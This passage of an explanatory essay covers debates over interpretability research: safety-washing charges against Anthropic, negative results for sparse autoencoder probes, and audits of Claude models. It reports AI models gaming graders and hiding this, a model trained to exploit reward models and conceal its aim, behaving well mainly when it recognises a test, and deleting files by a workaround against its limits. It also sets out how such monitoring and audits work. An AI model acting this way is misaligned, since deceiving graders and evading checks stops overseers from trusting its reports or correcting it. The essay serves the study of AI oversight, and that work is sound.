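Casper objected to headline claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". He called these motte-and-bailey claims, meaning that they suggest something bold but can be defended as something modest. The paper also left out earlier research on interpretability illusions, in which part of a network appears to have a clear meaning that does not hold on other data. Casper wrote that peer review normally catches such problems, but that Anthropic did not take part in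 it. The company and its employees promoted each new result with a burst of posts, and he thought Anthropic had arranged for a *New York Times* article to appear alongside this paper.

Casper's most serious example was the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz telling governments that "recent advancements" had "resolved" the black-box problem, the difficulty of seeing the logic behind a model's conclusions. He thought the way Anthropic presented its research seemed to have led to this claim.

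Commenters on his post mostly shared his worries about usefulness but found this part unfair. One said Anthropic's team had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, and the team had questioned in the paper whether its training objective captured "the fundamental thing we care about". Another wrote that the firm had lied to governments and had not been misled by Anthropic's hype. Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair" and agreed that Olah and colleagues did a good job of saying what remained to be done. But he still expected broad headlines to contribute to the public's misconception, and thought it somewhat reasonable to ask researchers to write defensively, so that their words were harder to misuse. He admitted that this effort might not be worth it.

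### Wording, policy and motive

The charge of safety-washing combines claims about Anthropic's wording, its effect on policy and its reasons for doing the research, and the evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The criticism of the wording is the best supported. The headline about large models is literally true of the model that Templeton and colleagues studied, but it rests on one layer of that model and doesn't indicate how much the features leave out. Templeton and colleagues are far more careful in the body of the paper, where they write that the work "does not show that any features are *actually* useful for safety", only that many seem plausibly useful. Anthropic's leaders sounded more confident in the press. In *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work*, Perrigo's (2024) *TIME* article published the same day as the research, Olah said that a connection between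 interpretability and safety had once seemed far off, and added, "I think that's no longer true." Amodei said in the same article that researchers were starting to make progress on an X-ray or MRI for models.

Same-day interviews suggest that Anthropic briefed journalists in advance, as companies and universities often do. But Perrigo also reported that the team had found nowhere near all of the features, that finding them all would take more computing power than training Claude had, and that nobody yet knew whether the safety features could reliably make a model safer. The summaries and interviews gave a more optimistic impression than the paper, but Anthropic did not hide the difficulties. The paper also appeared on the preprint server arXiv in May 2026. In the abstract, the researchers say they lack rigorous methods for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.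 The paper's list of key results still includes the headline that Casper criticised.

A false claim about advances in interpretability did reach governments. According to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, Andreessen Horowitz made the claim in a 2023 briefing to the US president and repeated it to the UK Parliament. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also made it at a US Senate forum. The May 2024 paper can't have caused a claim first made in 2023. Anthropic's promotion of earlier SAE research in October 2023 might have had some influence, but Andreessen Horowitz never specified which advances it meant.

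Nanda said publicly that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the statement was false, and that it was not a reasonable misinterpretation. Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. John Carmack, a programmer who had signed it, said he hadn't proofread it and called it "clearly incorrect". *If Anyone Builds It* reports no known attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record. This puts the responsibility mainly on the firm and the signatories. Casper offered no evidence that the claim changed any government's decision.

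The evidence about motive is the weakest. Casper pointed out that members of Anthropic's team knew there was demand for practical comparisons but had not yet provided them. That could be because the team cared about publicity, or because it thought it had to learn whether the method worked on large models before testing what it was good for.

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported less flattering results from tests of 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. The researchers turned each feature up and down and measured the model's general knowledge and bias on standard tests. Moderate steering preserved most of the model's general abilities, but stronger steering damaged them, sometimes making the model unusable. The effects were also hard to predict from a feature's label. When the researchers turned up a feature labelled "gender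 bias awareness", the model's gender bias score rose by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed answers about immigration by about 22%, while one for immigration changed them by only about 4%.

Two features, one for neutrality and one for considering multiple perspectives, tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested. But in a limited experiment, prompting controlled the model about as precisely as steering did. Anthropic concluded that feature steering might not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes, and noted that it had not compared the method with activation steering that uses labelled examples.

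This is close to the kind of testing Casper had asked for, although it lacks a full comparison with rivals. A company that wanted only good publicity from its research would have had little reason to publish it. Its publication therefore counts against the harshest version of the charge, but doesn't settle the question of motive, because candour can also help a reputation.

Anthropic's interpretability team does not appear to have answered the accusation directly, and Casper does not appear to have renewed or withdrawn it since 2025. He has worked with some of the people it concerned. Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who both co-wrote the 2024 SAE paper, joined him and many others in writing *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field's unsolved problems. It appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, *Transactions on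 Machine Learning Research*, in September 2025. Anthropic researchers therefore do sometimes submit work for peer review, though a joint survey of open problems is easier to submit than a company's own headline result.

### What success would bring

By October 2024, Casper thought interpretability might be about to become practically useful, and he wondered whether he had focused too much on its failures and too little on the consequences of success. A tool that beats every baseline would meet the engineering standard in his sequence, but it would reach only the fourth tier. If it helped companies build more powerful AI more than it reduced the risks, he wrote, all the work would have been "one big waste" for safety.

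The study of induction heads led to better network designs, which Potts counts as a success for interpretability. Segerie had listed the same designs as a harm in 2023, as an example of interpretability speeding up AI progress. He later judged that this part of his argument was probably wrong.

Casper expects useful tools to favour defenders, because he thinks it will generally be much easier to use them to remove an ability from a model than to add one. But he has "very limited confidence" that the leading developers would use them only for good, and he expects safety-washing and secrecy to make their use hard to monitor. A company could publish a demonstration of removing a dangerous ability from a model, and outsiders would still not know whether it was using the same tools to make its next model more capable.

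## Results on safety tasks and the replies of Anthropic researchers

Casper wanted interpretability tools to beat simpler methods at useful tasks. Two studies that Nanda co-wrote in early 2025 tested whether SAEs could, and the results led his team at Google DeepMind to change its research direction.

### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They had worked extensively on SAEs and wanted to know whether SAEs helped with a task that matters outside interpretability. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests to a chatbot, including requests wrapped in text meant to get around its safeguards.

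The usual tool for this is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because it uses all the activations, it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. The researchers expected a probe limited to a few SAE features to avoid this and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained both kinds on 4,046 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other collections, with new disguises. Some of the prompts looked harmful but were harmless, such as a request for synonyms of the words in a dangerous question.

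The researchers scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training examples. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs also seemed to lose relevant information. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the SAE's rebuilt activations instead of the real ones, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar test prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

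SAEs did help prepare the data. A feature that responds to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such flaws before the final comparison. This probably helped the linear probe too, so the scores somewhat understate what SAEs contributed.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAE probes on 113 datasets, so its results do not depend on a single task that might have suited SAEs badly. The tasks ranged from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, the researchers picked whichever probe did best on a validation set and tested it on new data. When they added SAE probes to the options, they picked one on 14 of the tasks, and overall performance fell slightly. They then made the tasks harder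 in ways they thought would favour SAEs, with very few examples, imbalanced classes, wrong labels or test data that differed from the training data, but SAEs gave no consistent advantage in any of these conditions. SAEs could reveal flaws in datasets, but so could looking at the texts that most strongly activated a linear probe. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers wrote that promising results for SAEs had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

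Smith and colleagues decided to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority because they thought the field had over-invested in it. They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for investigating strange behaviour. They also concluded that linear probes, a simpler way of looking inside models, worked well enough and needed little enough compute for companies to use them to monitor their leading models.

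### Marks's reply

Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher who works on auditing models, thought this was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce probes that work better on unfamiliar data. The experiment tested whether a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few understandable concepts, and he had never seen strong reasons to expect that. He thought a fairer test would let a person read the features and rule out the irrelevant ones. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should do better.

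Marks also thought that many people had been wrong to want SAEs to provide a complete and accurate list of everything a model computes, which they could check for anything dangerous. He had long doubted that such a list would be much more useful than a rough understanding. He reasoned that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague interpretability should be useful already. He was happy to treat an SAE as an elaborate way of sorting activations into groups, loosely linked to the model's mechanisms.

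He attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to discovering problems that nobody had anticipated. He thought most of the value lay in overseeing a model's thinking where no available data can isolate the part that matters. For example, a developer may want a model to say what it believes is correct, but training may have taught it to say what the human checker believes. When the two beliefs agree, the model gives the same answer either way. To tell from behaviour which one the model learned to say, the developer needs cases where the checker is wrong and somebody knows it, and these may not exist for questions that people can't answer. A developer who could see which belief the model was using would not need such cases.

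His worked example was the gender-bias experiment that Casper had praised. A classifier trained to tell professors from nurses, using biographies in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman, may learn gender instead of profession, and no example in the data would reveal the mistake. The usual fix is to collect biographies of female professors and male nurses. Marks and his co-authors instead examined the features the classifier relied on and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. He was impressed by this way of removing a known bias, but did not think interpretability was necessarily needed to discover one.

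Researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepted that the task was easier than it had looked and became less confident that the method would work on harder ones, but he did not think this affected the principle. A commenter asked whether the problem would arise in practice, since developers could put their effort into making better data instead of into interpretability. This objection is strong for biographies but weaker for the model that may be telling people what they believe, because extra effort won't produce labels that nobody knows how to assign.

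Marks defended SAEs but conceded that when a non-interpretability method beats an SAE, people should almost always conclude that interpretability as a whole is less needed than they thought. He counted a linear probe as such a method if its user only wants the classification and never examines the direction it finds. By that reasoning, the DeepMind result counts less against SAEs in particular and more against interpretability in general. Arthur Conmy, one of the DeepMind researchers, said he had become less optimistic about the whole field.

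Nanda answered that more than one experiment had changed his mind. Several other practical tests had failed, SAEs had shown many technical faults, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. If SAEs were as good as people hoped, he wrote, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases". He would have been satisfied with an SAE that came close to the probe, but the gap was large enough to suggest that the SAE had not found the right concepts. He agreed that researchers could choose much better tasks, and named Marks's own auditing work as an inspiration.

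Later evidence supports Nanda on the technical faults. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, tests SAEs on artificial data whose true features are known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. This test measures the quality of the decomposition itself, which Marks had said probing experiments fail to do. It does not refute his main argument, which never required a complete decomposition.

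### The auditing game

An alignment audit looks more like what Marks had in mind, because the auditors don't know what they are looking for. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), one group of researchers gave a model a secret aim, and four teams tried to find it. Amodei had cited this audit.

The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which are programs that imitate human judgement and score another model's answers during training. They taught it that reward models have 52 odd, fictional preferences, such as giving any recipe a higher score if it includes chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these preferences and never reveal why. It also exploited the other five, which showed that it had learned to seek high scores from reward models in general.

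The teams had different levels of access to the model and its training data. The three teams that could search a sample of the data found the aim, and the team without the data did not. The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes using an SAE. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, browsed the features that became active, and found one that responded to training documents about reward-model biases.

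A simple search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning found the incriminating documents just as well when Anthropic typed in the same sentence, although the earlier result had at first looked like reading a secret out of the model. Marks later counted this among the baseline results that lower the importance of interpretability in general. Some methods that used only the model's words also produced clues. When the researchers made the model write both sides of a conversation, the "user" sometimes asked revealing questions.

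SAEs did better when the auditor started from a symptom. A search for text similar to a chocolate omelette recipe finds only more recipes. But some of the features active while the model wrote such a recipe were for reward-model biases, and switching them on and off changed whether chocolate appeared. This is evidence that the features influenced the recipe, and a document search can't provide evidence of a cause. Anthropic concluded that its work did not yet show whether interpretability helps with audits in practice, and warned against comparing so few teams.

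### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the pragmatic turn

Later in 2025 Anthropic examined the internals of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the report on capabilities and safety published with the model, describes this as the first such audit of a leading language model, to Anthropic's knowledge. The main finding concerned test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test may be much less safe in use.

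Part of this was already visible in the model's behaviour. On one set of 100 artificial prompts that tempted it to misbehave, the model said it was being tested over 80% of the time and never misbehaved. Using an SAE, the researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and found that features for fake, fictional and machine-generated content had grown stronger on such tests. When they weakened the model's internal representations of artificial situations, it mentioned tests less often and, in some versions of the experiment, misbehaved on up to 8–9% of the prompts. Weakening random features caused no misbehaviour. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11% of these prompts without any such intervention, so test awareness explained only part of the newer model's better record.

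The experiment gave Anthropic a reason to distrust its own good scores that it could not have got from the scores alone. It is less clear that the experiment needed SAEs. The researchers used ten SAE features and four directions that they made by subtracting the activations for one short prompt from those for another, and both kinds had effects.

Nanda credited subtraction when he explained his team's change of direction in December 2025. He called it one of several "incredibly stupid methods" and said the old ambition of near-complete reverse engineering had contributed nothing. This slightly understates the contribution of SAEs, since the comparison of versions had helped make test awareness the focus of the audit, and one of the strongest effects in longer conversations came from an SAE feature. But it fits his wider conclusion from the evidence that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations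 when researchers don't know what is happening, and do worse than simple probes and steering when researchers already know which concept they want.

His team now starts with a goal that would make advanced AI safer, then picks a task on today's models that can show whether a method helps. Members still follow their curiosity, but aim to check after two weeks whether it has led to anything they can test. They also investigate models without looking inside them if that works better. One use he has in mind is investigating a model caught putting a security hole into monitoring software. Its developers would need rigorous evidence of whether it was confused or malicious before others would act. Such an investigation begins after someone has noticed bad behaviour, so it requires less of interpretability than Amodei's scan does.

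### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's newer tool is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in ordinary sentences. It consists of two further copies of the model under study. One copy receives an activation *h* and writes an explanation of it. The other, a shortened copy, sees only this explanation and tries to rebuild the activation as ĥ. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair to make the average of

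‖h − ĥ‖²

as small as possible. An explanation that captures more of the activation should allow a better reconstruction. Like the SAE's formula, this one doesn't reward the explanation for being true or even readable. The researchers first train the pair on summaries written by Claude so that it starts with sensible prose. The finished versions account for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Kantamneni, who had led the negative study of SAE probes, is one of the paper's three lead authors.

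The explanations contain many errors. They often invent details of the text the model was reading, and the rate of false claims did not fall with training. Claims about general themes are more reliable than specific ones, and a claim that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they cannot check claims about what the model was thinking this way. The first copy is also a full language model, so it could infer something plausible that was never in the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the method non-mechanistic for this reason. Its successes support looking inside models, but they provide little support for studying features and circuits.

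Anthropic used an early form of the tool, together with SAEs and simple probes, on Claude Mythos Preview. It offered this model only to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking. The following cases come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model and from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Most concern early versions of the model.

| What the transcript showed | What the internal tools added |
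|---|---|
| The model used a macro against instructions and added a variable saying that it had not | Explanations describing the variable as a trick to mislead a grader |
| It saw a forbidden answer by accident, used it, and wrote that its stated uncertainty should not look implausibly small | No worrying features during the accident, then features for cheating and avoiding suspicion |
| It lacked a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them | A feature for guilt over wrongdoing |
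| It refused to help buy enriched uranium on a simulated black market | Explanations describing the conversation as a safety test |

In the first three cases, a careful reader of the transcript could have seen that something was wrong, though the tools helped to find such transcripts and suggested a motive. In the last case, the model's words gave no sign of a problem. In Anthropic's automated tests, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness of being tested, most of it unspoken, compared with about 0.3% in real use inside the company. A simple probe for test awareness was noisy and agreed only weakly with the written explanations. Without an independent record of what the model recognised, this disagreement can't show which method was wrong.

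Anthropic struggled to trace changes in bad behaviour during training to particular internal representations, but in some cases it found the responsible training data by searching for key phrases. It also monitored SAE features during training and sometimes fixed problems they revealed, though it never trained the model directly on those features. This only partly follows Amodei's advice to keep interpretability checks separate from training.

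The text explanations did help researchers find a cause when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations suggested that the model was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and found such examples.

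Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of test awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and on less than 1% of ordinary conversations with Claude. The 26% does not mean that the model was 26% sure, or that it was certainly aware a quarter of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points in each response and counted the whole response if any one explanation mentioned a test. If the 50 explanations were independent, a rate of *q* per explanation would give

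1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

per response, so 0.6% of explanations would be enough to produce 26%. The contrast with real use is better evidence than the figure itself, though ordinary conversations differ from coding problems in many ways. In a closer comparison, with coding sessions inside Anthropic, the tool flagged 2 of 50, and both were conversations about designing tests.

The researchers also changed how much each situation resembled a test, and the readings moved in the expected direction. In seven tests where the model never mentioned being tested, the readings were above 5%. In a blackmail test, however, the tool found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because the sampled points mostly missed the relevant passage. Asking the model afterwards whether it had been tested might also work, but a deceptive model could lie.

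The tool did best against other methods in a stricter repeat of the auditing game, with an AI agent as the auditor. Neither the agent nor its tools had access to the training data that gave the model its aim. The agent found the aim 12–15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help under any conditions. When the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, which contained the planted material, plain search worked well and the new tool added nothing. The tool therefore helped where auditors most need it, since there may be no document that reveals a real flaw. However, it generates hundreds of words for each activation and is too slow to run on every step of a long transcript.

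### The 2027 goal

Amodei, Olah, Lindsey and Batson do not appear to have said publicly whether interpretability is on course to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, or what result would count as success. The shift Lindsey described towards research with near-term uses suggests that Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to Nanda's position. Lindsey and Batson also co-wrote the paper on natural language autoencoders, which recommends using these autoencoders mainly to generate hypotheses that researchers then check by other means.

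The published evidence is strongest on test awareness. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations appeared largely able to distinguish tests from real use, and that this had only modestly affected its behaviour so far. However, researchers already knew to look for this problem, and Anthropic's goal is to use interpretability to detect most problems.

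The closest figure to a detection rate is the 12–15% from the auditing game, which tested one model with one planted aim. A scan used only to warn developers might do better, because flagging a hidden aim is easier than explaining it. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant many different problems in many models, include some models without planted problems to count false alarms, and give the auditors no hint of what to expect. Even then, the detection rate might differ for flaws that nobody planted.
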